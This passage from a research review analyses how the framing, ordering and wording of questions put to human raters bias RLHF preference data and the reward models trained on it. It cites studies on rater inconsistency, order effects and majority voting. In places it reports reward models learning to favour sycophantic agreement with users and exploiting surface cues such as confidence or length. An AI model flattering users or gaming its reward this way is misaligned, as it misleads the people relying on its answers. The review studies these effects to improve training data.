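Even these pairs aren't clearly equivalent. One Goldman Sachs prompt asks which degrees senior executives commonly hold, and the other asks where the chief executive went to college. Raters could agree on those because both are obviously harmless. One of the app prompts specifies "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps. Ghafouri and colleagues elsewhere treat a stated safe purpose as a reason to lower a prompt's harm score, so by their own rule these two may differ. One reactor prompt describes rapidly increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms, and the other describes maximizing power output. A rater could reasonably picture a saboteur in one and a reckless operator in the other.

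Whether raters move in the same direction matters for training. Many individuals gave the two app prompts very different scores, but the averages differ by only 1.1 points, so most of that variation would average out. The reactor prompts differ by 14.9 points on average. The evidence for a shared wording effect in PluriHarms therefore comes only from the reactor pair.

The analysis also lacks a baseline, because raters did not score the same prompt twice. Some of the 16.7% must be ordinary unreliability that would appear even with identical wording. As one sign of this, in 7.9% of the 392 observations of pairs that did differ in substance, raters scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher than the worse one.

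Ghafouri and colleagues added a survey of 15 people, who scored both versions of two reworded prompts. The average scores for the two versions differed by 17.7 points across the two pairs, and the difference was statistically significant for one pair. Only about 13% of participants (two people) had a gap of 15 points or more on either pair. These figures are hard to reconcile, because even if the other 13 people all moved by nearly 15 points in the same direction, those two would have needed to move by about 35 points each to produce that average. The survey materials also include a change to the question itself, from how much people "like" an answer to how much they "prefer" it. This change is closer to Rugg's poll, but the reported results cover only the reworded prompts.

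### Scoring the same reply twice

Repeat ratings could supply the missing baseline. PRISM, the dataset of scored chatbot replies, accidentally includes some because a few people rated the same exchange more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues report that 136 of 683 near-duplicate pairs (20%) had scores at least 15 points apart.

But only 65 of the 136 cases involved the same prompt and the same reply, and only 44 of those also involved the same model. In the other 71, raters may simply have liked one reply better than another. The paper doesn't report how many identical exchanges received similar scores, so we can't calculate a rate of inconsistency from these cases.

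The scores in the 44 remaining cases differ by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. The average is high partly because the researchers excluded every case with a gap below 15. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, were among the non-attitudes. A strong link between content and category was close to inevitable, because the coders assigned categories using the type of content and whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it. Ghafouri and colleagues nevertheless take the link as support for their taxonomy.

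Some people gave very different scores to the same text when it was repeated, but this isn't evidence of a framing effect, because neither the text nor the question changed.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent raters tended to judge prompts less harmful, with a correlation of −0.65 between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average. The paper reports that filtering out the inconsistent raters changes the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. If these findings hold, developers who treat all raters alike might be training models to be too permissive.

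Inconsistency here, though, refers to how much a rater's scores vary across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or child harm, rather than across repeated or reworded versions of one prompt. The researchers divided each rater's variation within a theme by the variation expected if that rater's scores were grouped at random. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across themes.

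A rater can get a high ratio by reading carefully. Suppose five prompts about children range from a question about school records to a request for help with abuse. One rater scores all five at 95, and another scores them 10, 30, 60, 85 and 100. The second will probably look less consistent and more lenient on this measure, but may be judging each prompt on its merits while the first reacts to the topic. The rest of the analysis fits this explanation fairly well. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted the ratio, and it varied much more between themes than between raters, as it would if some themes contained a wider range of prompts.

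The changed labels don't identify framing as the reason raters differ either. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and used a score of 50 as the cutoff for harm. Compared with draws from all raters, 17 prompts changed label when they drew only from the more consistent half, and 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. These changes show that the choice of raters matters a lot when each prompt has only five, but splitting raters by strictness would also change labels near the cutoff.

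### Scoring responses or choosing between them

Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people often chose one bet but put a higher price on another. Bansal and colleagues ran a similar comparison with AI responses. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for single responses and choices between two responses, with ties allowed. When they converted the scores into preferences, the results matched the choices for only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

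Most of the disagreement involves ties. In 45% of pairs, one method produced a winner and the other didn't. The methods produced opposite winners in 14.2% of pairs, which is a third of the pairs where both produced a winner. That proportion matters most for training, since developers usually discard ties.

Not all of this is due to the method. The two sets of judgments appear to come from different people, and people often disagree even when they answer the same question. In the same study, one rater's choice agreed with the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. The responses were also hard to tell apart, since all came from one model and about 80% scored above 4. Pairs on which the methods disagreed tended to be closer in quality. To isolate the effect of the method, researchers would need to have the same people use both methods, with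 a delay between them, and repeat each method as a baseline.

It is also unclear why scoring and choosing give different results. Bansal and colleagues write in their abstract that people gave denser responses higher scores but favored accuracy when choosing between responses. In an example they discuss in detail, people did the reverse, choosing the denser response after others had marked it down for density. So far the difference has no consistent direction, unlike the one in Lichtenstein and Slovic's betting experiments.

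Whether judges score responses separately or choose between them can nevertheless change which model looks better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its choices between responses, then used each to select the best of 64 responses. Human judges evaluated the selected responses against those of a reference model. When the judges chose between responses, selection raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points with the choice-trained model and by 5.3 with the score-trained one. When they scored responses separately, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.3 points with the choice-trained model and 5 with the score-trained one.

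The two kinds of judgment match much better in the later HelpSteer2-Preference data, where the difference between two responses' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference between them. But the raters gave both judgments in one sitting, so they could easily keep their answers consistent. The researchers also removed outlying judgments before averaging. Raters' agreement on preferences was only moderate before any filtering, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), and was 0.878 afterward.

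Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report that raters preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. They take this as evidence that comparison picks up finer distinctions than scoring does. That may be true, but they averaged the three most similar judgments for each task, which could turn guesses into preferences. Suppose raters have no opinion, cannot call a tie, and pick "slightly better" for either response at random. With three raters, all three judgments will match in a quarter of tasks. With four raters, at least three will match in 62.5% of tasks, and with five, at least three always will. Each of those tasks would show a preference, so the 45.5% figure is not much evidence of real distinctions unless the raters' reasons support it.

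How a vendor trains its raters might also affect how strongly they express a preference. In HelpSteer3-Preference, labels from Scale AI cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while labels from another vendor, Translated, cluster around no preference. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have encouraged stronger judgments, or that Translated's prompts, which came from an older source, ShareGPT, were easier. Neither explanation fits all the data, because Scale AI also labeled HelpSteer2-Preference, which clusters around no preference, and the code prompts also came from ShareGPT but drew strong judgments.

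### Unnoticed swaps

Wu's experiment tests how firmly people hold to a choice, not whether framing changes it, because participants had already chosen before the swap. They held their choices weakly, but fewer people adopted the new choice than the 91% of swaps that drew no objection would suggest.

AI raters compared the written justifications for all 200 swaps with both responses. They found that 34.5% matched the response the participant had originally chosen, 21% clearly drew on the substituted response, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either, as in "Good response. I like it". The AI raters counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the displayed response was not their choice, so criticizing it didn't count. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterward.

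Wu also found that participants' original choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This result may matter more for training. Raters probably had little reason to prefer either response in many of these pairs, so a small effect of order or wording could decide the label. Wu randomized which response appeared on which side, so the 1,000 original choices could also provide an estimate of the position effect.

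### Raters' working conditions

Raters' moods and working conditions might influence their choices too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters working under prolonged stress may start to prefer different responses, perhaps ones that offer emotional validation sooner. In their model, each response's score depends on the rater's state as well as the text, and the reward model learns an average over the states that occur in the data. If raters at one vendor have the same workload and see the same disturbing material, their choices could shift in the same direction, and averaging would not remove the shift.

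Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present a hypothesis, with predictions and a plan to test them, but no data from raters. They note that public evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labeling, not from preference ranking, and suggest that people who do both kinds of work could carry the strain from one to the other. Testing this would require records of what each rater had seen and for how long, which public datasets usually lack.

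### What still rests on psychology

The disagreement between scores and choices is the best-supported effect here, although nobody has properly separated it from ordinary disagreement between people. When two responses are shown on a screen, the average effect of position is probably no more than a few percentage points and could be close to zero. Raters clearly give unstable scores to some prompts and replies, but it is much less certain that rewording moves raters in the same direction, because the PluriHarms evidence depends on a single pair of prompts.

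None of these studies reports a test like the disease problem or Rugg's poll. The closest equivalent would be to ask half the raters which response is better and the other half which is worse, or to ask half whether a model "should be allowed to" give a particular answer and the other half whether it "should be forbidden to" give it. It is reasonable to expect preference raters to respond as students and poll respondents did, especially in close or value-laden comparisons, but this is an inference from psychology. Researchers have run controlled experiments on the order of labeling tasks, but in hate-speech labeling, where people classify posts rather than choose between responses.

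## Which of these effects a reward model can learn

A standard reward model scores only the text of a prompt and one response, so it can reproduce a framing effect only if the effect correlates with something in that text. The same is true of direct preference optimization, because its score also depends only on the prompt and the response.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, the date or the criterion the rater had in mind. They prove that a model with unlimited data will still rank responses by their average value if the hidden context adds independent random noise to the value of each response, and the noise follows the same well-behaved distribution for every response. *From Constitutions to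 Control* (2026) argues that a reward model that scores responses on a fixed list of criteria has less capacity to learn a bias that depends on information outside the list.

An effect also disappears if it raises a rater's opinion of both responses equally, as a generous mood might, because the Bradley–Terry loss uses only the difference between the responses' scores. Only effects that help one response more than the other can matter. The sizes given for these effects below are assumed for illustration.

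### Order, when either response is equally likely to come first

In 1977 the statisticians Davidson and Beaver added an order term to the Bradley–Terry model. The same term can represent home advantage in sports. In terms of scores, the first response gets a bonus b, which is negative if raters favor the second. If response A's score is Δ above B's, raters choose A with probability σ(Δ + b) when A comes first and σ(Δ − b) when it comes second. If the developer uses each order equally often, the overall chance is:

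P(A preferred to B) = ½[σ(Δ + b) + σ(Δ − b)]

When the responses are equally good, Δ is zero and the two terms in the brackets add to 1, so each response wins half the time. When A is better, it gains less from coming first than it loses from coming second, because the logistic curve flattens as the probability approaches 1. In the earlier example, where Δ was 1 and position was worth 0.5, A's win rate fell from 73.1% to 72.0% and the fitted gap fell from 1 to about 0.94. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIAL* that an order effect pulls the average toward one half but never past it, so the better response still wins more than half the time.

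A small bonus shrinks all gaps by a similar, small proportion. At b = 0.5, no gap shrinks by more than about 6%, and at b = 0.13, the value that would explain the split in HelpSteer2-Preference, the gaps shrink by less than half a percent. Shrinking every score by 6% affects the policy about as much as making the penalty for moving away from its starting point 6% stronger.

A large bonus distorts the scores less uniformly. Suppose A is two points better than B, B is two points better than C, and b is 2. Choices between A and B imply a gap of 1.05, as do choices between B and C. Together these put A 2.10 above C, but direct choices between A and C imply a gap of 2.74. No set of three scores fits all of these choices exactly. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit still ranks A first and C last.

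### When one model's responses get the better slot

Random order works because a response's slot then has nothing to do with its text. Suppose instead that a developer compares an old model with a new one, and the new model's responses appear in the favored slot 80% of the time. They gain b in 80% of comparisons and lose b in the other 20%, for a net advantage of roughly:

(2 × 0.8 − 1)·b = 0.6b

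With b = 0.5 this comes to 0.3 (the exact figure for equally good responses is 0.296). A response from the new model could be 0.2 points worse than the other response and still win 53% of comparisons, and collecting more labels in the same way would not change that.

The reward model's input doesn't include which model wrote a response, but the style often indicates it. If the new model often uses headings and bulleted lists, the reward model can learn to score them higher in responses from any model.

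Reward models seem to respond to the style of particular language models. *CHARM* (2025) compared five reward models' scores for various language models with those models' user ratings on Chatbot Arena, and found that some language models scored much higher than their ratings justified. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models favor text that a particular language model is especially likely to write. It suggests that reward models may learn the styles of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which are common in public preference data. Neither paper traces the preference to positions on a screen, so they support only the second half of this argument.

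Cai and colleagues provide some evidence for the first half, though from simulations and AI judges rather than people. When they simulated judges who saw the same item of each pair first 75% of the time, methods that ignored order ranked the items less accurately. With real AI judges, rankings that pooled all verdicts regardless of order became much worse when 95% of comparisons used the same order. In human data, it is often unknown whether source and slot are linked, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues couldn't rule out a link in HelpSteer3-Preference. A developer can prevent the problem by randomizing the order of every pair, without knowing how large b is.

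### Cues in the text

A cue in the text, such as a confident tone, stays with the response wherever it appears on the screen. Let f be 1 for a confident response and 0 for any other, and let w be the number of points that raters add for confidence. Their choices then follow:

P(A preferred to B) = σ([r(A) + w·f(A)] − [r(B) + w·f(B)])

This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula with r + w·f in place of r. A reward model can fit these choices perfectly by learning r + w·f, so the framing bias won't show up as a poor fit.

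Suppose A is 0.3 points better than B, but B sounds confident and w is 0.4. Raters then choose A only 47.5% of the time. With 100 labels on this pair, B has about a two-in-three chance of getting more votes than A, and collecting more labels makes this wrong ranking more likely. With 10,000 labels, B's lead is five standard errors, so B is practically certain to get more votes.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that it's impossible to determine from the comparisons how much of a score is due to the cue. For any set of scores, adding a point to the quality of every confident response and subtracting a point from w leaves every predicted choice the same. In 48 sets of verdicts from AI judges, the data fit every assumed value of the cue's weight equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't change this. A developer can estimate the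 order effect b, however, because the same two responses can appear in both orders.

The formula also doesn't determine whether w·f is a bias. If people are right to value confidence in a certain kind of answer, the effect of confidence belongs in r. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to exploit surface cues. Those cues predicted the chosen responses in its training data, so using them helped the model do what it was trained to do, which was to predict choices.

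How often raters favor a cue isn't quite enough to predict whether a reward model will favor it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze responses that agree with a user's mistaken belief. They show that, when the Bradley–Terry model fits, agreement gets a higher average reward than correction only if the log-odds of raters preferring agreement are positive on average. Suppose an agreeing response wins 60% of comparisons against nine of ten corrections, but only 1% against the tenth, which is excellent. It wins 54% overall, but its log-odds are 0.41 against each of the first nine and −4.60 against the tenth. These average −0.09, so agreement gets the lower average reward.

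### The wording of the question

The question put to raters usually has the same wording throughout a dataset, so the wording can't explain why one label differs from another. It can still determine what all the labels measure. If the wording makes cautious responses seem half a point better, a reward model can learn to add that half point from the cautious text in the responses, even though its input doesn't include the question.

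In Rugg's poll, the gap in favor of prohibiting speeches against democracy was 1.10 with the "allow" wording and 0.16 with the "forbid" wording. If a developer pooled equal numbers of answers to both questions, 64.5% would favor prohibition and the fitted gap would be 0.60, which doesn't describe the public's answer to either one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the effect of a much larger change in the question raters are asked. Raters for the HH-RLHF dataset chose the more helpful response in some pairs and the more harmless one in others. The researchers trained one reward model on each kind of label and a third on both. They then measured how often each model agreed with raters about helpfulness, and how often it scored a harmful response above a safe one when the prompt was a jailbreak, an attempt to trick a model into harmful behavior.

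| Training labels | Agreement with raters on helpfulness | Harmful response scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 72.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness | 49.5% | 3.7% |
| Both | 68.2% | 25.1% |

The model trained on harmlessness labels did no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Raters had deliberately different instructions for the two kinds of label, so the table gives little evidence of how much a small change in wording would affect a model. It does show that a reward model can learn the effect of the question raters were asked, even when that question is never part of its input.

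Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that when raters answer different questions, a reward model given unlimited data from evenly sampled pairs ranks each response by its average chance of beating the others, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This rule can give little weight to strong preferences. In their example, an admissions chatbot learns to say less about grants for low-income students because most of its users have high incomes and slightly prefer other content, even though low-income users would benefit greatly. Similarly, if most raters saw one wording of a question, their labels could outweigh those from raters who saw a better wording.

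Telling raters to ignore a cue may not keep it out of the reward model. *From Constitutions to Control* examined preferences from Gemma, a Google model told to follow the written principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the reward model fitted to Gemma's choices gave sycophancy a positive weight. The rater here was an AI, and people might follow such an instruction better or worse.

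### What a majority vote removes

Developers often collect several labels for each pair and keep the majority's choice. Suppose each rater picks the better response 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority vote of five raters will be right 84% of the time, because at least three of them have to be wrong for the vote to go wrong. With 25 raters, it will be right 98% of the time.

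Now suppose the wording of the question makes the worse response look better in a fifth of pairs. Raters are right 40% of the time on those pairs and 77.5% on the rest, so each is still right 70% of the time overall.

| Raters per pair | Majority correct, unrelated mistakes | Majority correct, shared mistakes on a fifth of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 80% |
| 25 | 98% | 83% |
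| Very many | 100% | 80% |

Voting helps at first because it corrects mistakes on the other four-fifths of pairs. After that, adding raters makes the result slightly worse, because a small group sometimes gets a misleading pair right by luck and a large group almost never does. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which shared influences make each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

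Majority voting can also exaggerate a bias that raters share. If two responses are equally good and every rater's bias adds 0.5 to the score of one of them, each rater will choose it 62% of the time, but a majority of five will choose it 72% of the time. A model trained on the majority labels would learn a gap of 0.95 between the two responses. Real differences in quality grow by about the same factor, so the bias stays roughly the same size relative to them. Voting also exaggerates order bias if all five raters see a pair in the same order, but that bias would still average out over many pairs with random order.

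A bias in some raters can shift a reward model even if every rater's judgment is statistically independent of the others. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a hypothetical example in which a fifth of labels come from raters under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. If the two responses would otherwise be evenly matched, that kind's share of choices rises from 50% to 53%, and the fitted reward gap rises by 0.12.

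Correlation between raters is a separate problem because it makes a large workforce provide less information than its size suggests. *Odds Law* calculates that, with a correlation of 0.1, the votes of a thousand raters concentrate no better than those of about ten independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk get 48 independent raters from the same numbers because they assume that raters work in five groups of 200 and are correlated only within their group. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters.

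High agreement between raters may therefore mean that the label is right or that the raters share a bias. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels with AI judges, continues to allow for both possibilities as new judgments come in.

### What held-out accuracy can miss

To test a reward model, developers usually set aside some of the labels and measure how often the model predicts them. If the same raters answered the same question for both sets, the test labels contain the same bias as the training labels. In the example with the confident response, the test would favor a model that had learned the bias. That model would score B higher and match 52.5% of the test labels for that pair, while a model that had learned quality alone would score A higher and match 47.5%. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since it measures agreement with labels rather than the quality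 of the policy that developers eventually train.

Collecting the test data from different people than the training data solves part of the problem. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) tested models on examples written by people who had not contributed to the training data, and found evidence of annotator bias in two of three language-understanding datasets. It recommends keeping training and test annotators separate. Doing so can expose the habits of particular raters, but new raters will probably also like confident answers, and if they read the same instructions, they will share any bias the wording causes.

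A drop in accuracy is hard to interpret for the same reason. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two corrections for length weakened the link between length and reward but also lowered accuracy on preference labels. Accuracy may have fallen because the corrections removed real information about quality, or because the test labels favored long responses.

Pairs of responses that differ in only one feature can reveal cues that a reward model relies on more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) built such pairs for several features, including length and jargon, and found that reward models and AI judges disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of evaluations. If the human judges share a model's bias, they and the model will agree, so detecting that bias requires an outside standard, such as a fact-check or labels from a differently worded question.

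### Where the formulas stop applying

Pairwise reward models read both responses at once, so they can learn an order effect directly. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that one such model, RRM-7B, scored 75.8 on a test of instruction following with the responses in their original order and 29.6 with the order reversed. This effect may not come from the raters. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) attributes position bias to the language model the reward model starts from, and counters it by training on every pair in both orders. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) also flips the order during training. In *Writing-Zero* (2025), a pairwise model that at first favored the second response moved close to an even split during reinforcement learning. Raters' own order effects could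 enter a pairwise model if developers fed it the responses in the order the raters saw, but shuffling the responses would prevent this.

The order formula also assumes that b is the same for every response. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias in AI judges is strongest when the responses are close in quality. A constant b can also produce this pattern. With b = 0.5, swapping the order changes the chance of choosing A by 24 percentage points when the responses are equally good, and by 5 percentage points when A is three points better.

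The problem is more serious if some responses benefit more than others from coming first. For example, a long response might make raters too tired to read the next one properly. If the long response, A, gains 0.8 from coming first and a shorter one, B, gains only 0.2, A will win 57% of comparisons even when the two are equally good and each comes first half the time. A's remaining advantage is about half the difference between the two bonuses, or 0.3. Because A's length is part of its text, the model can learn to reward it despite the counterbalancing.

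The formulas treat each label separately, but raters judge many pairs in a row. A mediocre pair may look better after a terrible one, but this lifts both responses, so the effect on the comparison mostly cancels. The effect of fatigue may not cancel. If raters come to prefer short answers as they tire, the model will learn roughly their average preference over a session. If the developer also puts medical prompts at the end of every session, the model can learn that short answers are especially good for medical questions.

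Some cues depend on the prompt as well as the response. For example, the same sentence can agree with one user and contradict another. Because a reward model takes the prompt as input, it can learn to favor agreement with the user, whatever the user's opinion. Shapira and colleagues point out that this can happen even when a dataset includes users on both sides of an issue, so balancing the opinions in the prompts won't remove the bias.

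The formulas describe what a model would learn with unlimited data and enough capacity to fit every choice. Shapira and colleagues give a bound for models that fit the choices less closely. If the model's predictions are off by an average of two percentage points, and all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, then raters' average tilt toward agreement must exceed 0.22 for the theorem to guarantee that the model also favors agreement. A smaller tilt may or may not carry over to the model, and finding out requires training one on the labels.

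## Experiments that change how raters are asked and then train a model

The most direct way to test whether a framing effect reaches a model is to collect labels under two framings and train a model on each set. Researchers have done this with hate-speech labels and with choices between routes in a simple driving game. The nearest equivalent for language-model responses is an experiment that swapped labels artificially.

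### Screen layouts for labeling tweets

Raters seem to label more tweets as hate speech when they are asked about hate speech before offensive language. In *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2022) asked raters whether tweets contained each. When both questions were on one screen, raters marked 41.3% of tweets as hate speech. When each question had its own screen, they marked 46.6% if the hate speech question came first and 39.3% if it came second. The order made little difference to the share marked as offensive, which was 35.4% with one order and 33.8% with the other.

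In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) extended the experiment by training models on the labels. They recruited 917 raters in the United States and randomly assigned each to one of five arrangements. All read the same definitions and examples, then labeled up to 50 tweets from a set of 3,000. Three people labeled each tweet in every arrangement, so differences between the arrangements can't come from the tweets.

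| Arrangement | Marked as hate speech | Marked as offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

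Raters used both labels least when the questions shared a screen. Some may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing the two categories together may have made people distinguish them more sharply. Kern and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and say they should have included a version with the boxes in reverse order.

The effect of order was smaller than in the earlier study. When each tweet had two screens, putting hate speech first raised the share of hate speech labels by only 1.4 percentage points. Kern and colleagues report a t statistic of 5.93 for this difference, but a simple calculation that treats every label as independent puts it at about two standard errors. Raters who went through all their tweets twice used the second label less often, whichever label it was, perhaps because they were tired. In a follow-up study summarized in Beck's *Improving Annotation Quality*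 (2025), raters became slightly less likely to mark a text as hateful or offensive as they worked through the task.

### Classifiers trained on each layout

Kern and colleagues used each set of labels to train BERT, a small language model then widely used to classify text. They trained on 2,250 tweets, tested on the other 750 and repeated the process with ten random seeds. The models predicted new labels from the arrangement they were trained on no better than labels from the others, which suggests that they had not learned the peculiarities of that arrangement.

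This is evidence against strong propagation, but the tests couldn't have detected every kind of effect. Kern and colleagues mainly used balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on the hate-speech labels and its accuracy on the other labels. Because only about 30% of the labels were hate speech, a model that flags more tweets usually gains more accuracy on the first group than it loses on the second. A model trained on labels from raters who chose hate speech more often would therefore have an advantage on every test set, even one labeled by raters who chose it less often. Their other measure depends only on how well a model ranks tweets with the label above tweets without it, so it isn't affected by how many tweets the model flags.

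Both measures can detect a change in which tweets raters single out. Such a change also matters for a reward model, whereas general leniency does not, because it raises the scores of both responses and cancels out. The null result is therefore relevant to preference data, even though these models were classifiers that judged one text at a time. The study could still have missed a small effect, since each tweet had only three labels per arrangement and raters often disagreed.

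The models' predictions give some evidence that layout had an effect. Kern and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. On offensive language, the four models trained on labels from separate screens agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the single-screen model at only 0.68 to 0.75. Every arrangement had different raters, so a change of raters alone doesn't seem to shift predictions that far. The single-screen raters marked fewer tweets as offensive, and the model trained on their labels may have learned to do the same.

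On hate speech, no model differed from the others in this way. The five models agreed at 0.75 to 0.84, whereas the majority labels from the five arrangements agreed at 0.48 to 0.60. Much of the difference between the sets of labels apparently disappeared in training, as the averaging view predicts.

Later work has extended the findings about labels more than those about trained models. In an experiment Beck describes, people checking labels presented as an AI system's output corrected fewer of them when reporting an error also meant supplying the right value. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) finds that language models that label data are also sensitive to task design, a question Kern and colleagues had left open. Accounting for variation between runs, task designs and models increased the margin of error on an estimate to 12.8 percentage points. The paper also points out that a model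 can give the same labels every time under one design and different labels under another, so repeating one design can't reveal this sensitivity.

### A driving game with a known reward

The true value of a helpful response is unknown, so it is hard to tell whether changing the question improves a reward model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* avoids this difficulty by using a game whose scoring the researchers chose. A player drives a van around a grid. Each move normally subtracts one point, a coin adds one, reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50. Participants learned these rules and then chose between two short paths at a time. The learning algorithm had to infer the scoring from their choices alone.

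Learning a reward model from people's preferences requires an assumption about how they compare unfinished paths. The usual assumption is that they compare partial return, the points collected along each path. Another is that they compare regret, which measures how far each path's decisions fell short of the best possible play.

Suppose the van starts four moves from its destination. Path A heads straight there for three moves, scoring −3 and stopping one move short. Path B turns aside for two coins, scoring −1 and stopping five moves away. Partial return favors B by two points. If there are no more coins on the way, the van can still finish with 46 points after path A but only 44 after path B. A therefore has no regret and B has a regret of 2, so regret favors A by two points. Under the usual logistic formula, 88% of people would choose B if they compared partial return, and 88% would choose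 A if they compared regret. If people choose A, an algorithm that assumes they compared partial return will infer that they dislike coins.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit whichever assumption the algorithm used. They showed some participants each path's partial return or regret, trained others to calculate it, and changed only the question for others. The table gives the share of choices that matched the target measure, first for the control group and then for the group that received the change. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference. The last column compares the reward learned from the two groups' choices.

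| Change | Target | People (changed, control) | Choices matching the target | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the measure | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% → 75.3%* | Better |
| Showing the measure | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% → 75.8%* | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% → 75.5%* | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% → 75.4%* | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% → 86.3%* | Better |
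| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% → 65.2%* | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |
| New question, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Better |
| New question, game with chance | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

The researchers judged each learned reward by computing the best way to drive according to it and scoring that driving under the real rules. They called the driving near-optimal if its score was more than 90% of the way from random driving to perfect driving. They compared how often each group's choices led to near-optimal driving with training sets of different sizes.

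### Showing the measure and training people to use it

Displaying the measure to people had a large effect, although nobody told them to use it. This isn't a practical method, because a developer would need to know the reward already to calculate the measure. But the result shows that information on the screen can change which path people choose when they already know the scoring rules.

The training used worked examples and practice pairs with feedback. The researchers also changed the question for the trained groups, for example asking those who had learned partial return which path had the highest "score so far". The results therefore combine the effects of training and wording, and the new question comes close to asking for a calculation instead of a preference.

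Participants didn't always agree with the rule they had learned. People trained on partial return were asked how often they agreed that the better path was the one with the higher score so far. Their answers averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). People trained on regret gave their rule an average of 6.3. Some people therefore seem to have set their own view aside, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't intend.

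Training people to use partial return made their choices fit the algorithm's assumption much better, yet the learned reward got worse. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the pairs of paths people compared. When both paths have three moves, adding a point to the reward for every move raises both totals equally, so one can't tell from the choices whether a move adds or subtracts points. If the learned reward is positive for every move, the best plan may be to keep driving and never arrive. The learned rewards improved after the researchers added 50 artificial labels on pairs in which one path reached the destination early.

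In another experiment, people trained on the delivery game and then judged paths in a spaceship game. Training on partial return carried over to the new game, but training on regret didn't. The researchers suspect that the regret group was tired, because it found it harder to focus and felt less able to calculate regret. The control group's choices also already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room for improvement.

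### Changing only the question

The question experiment is closest to Rugg's poll. The researchers asked the control group, "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to use partial return, they asked a second group, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage people to use regret, they asked a third group, "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The "immediate outcomes" question significantly raised the share of choices matching partial return, by about ten percentage points. The "decision-making" question did not significantly change the share matching regret. Even so, both groups' choices led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's when the algorithm assumed that raters chose by the measure their question targeted.

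The researchers then added tunnels that sent the van to a random location, so a good decision could end badly. Regret measures only the quality of the decision, while another measure, change in expected return, also depends on where the van comes out. To encourage people to use change in expected return, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The question did not significantly shift choices toward that measure, but it did shift them significantly toward regret. The "decision-making" question again had no significant effect, although the share of choices matching regret fell by almost five points. Of the four attempts to change people's choices through wording alone, one worked as intended and one had a significant but unplanned effect.

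The successful result warrants caution for several reasons. Each group had only nine people, who labeled about 50 pairs each. The significance tests compared individual choices, so two or three people who chose unusually could have produced much of the difference. The researchers also excluded 33 of the 60 participants for doing badly on a test of the rules or preferring a path that ended at a sheep. These exclusions came after random assignment and removed 50% to 59% of each group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than the question they answered.

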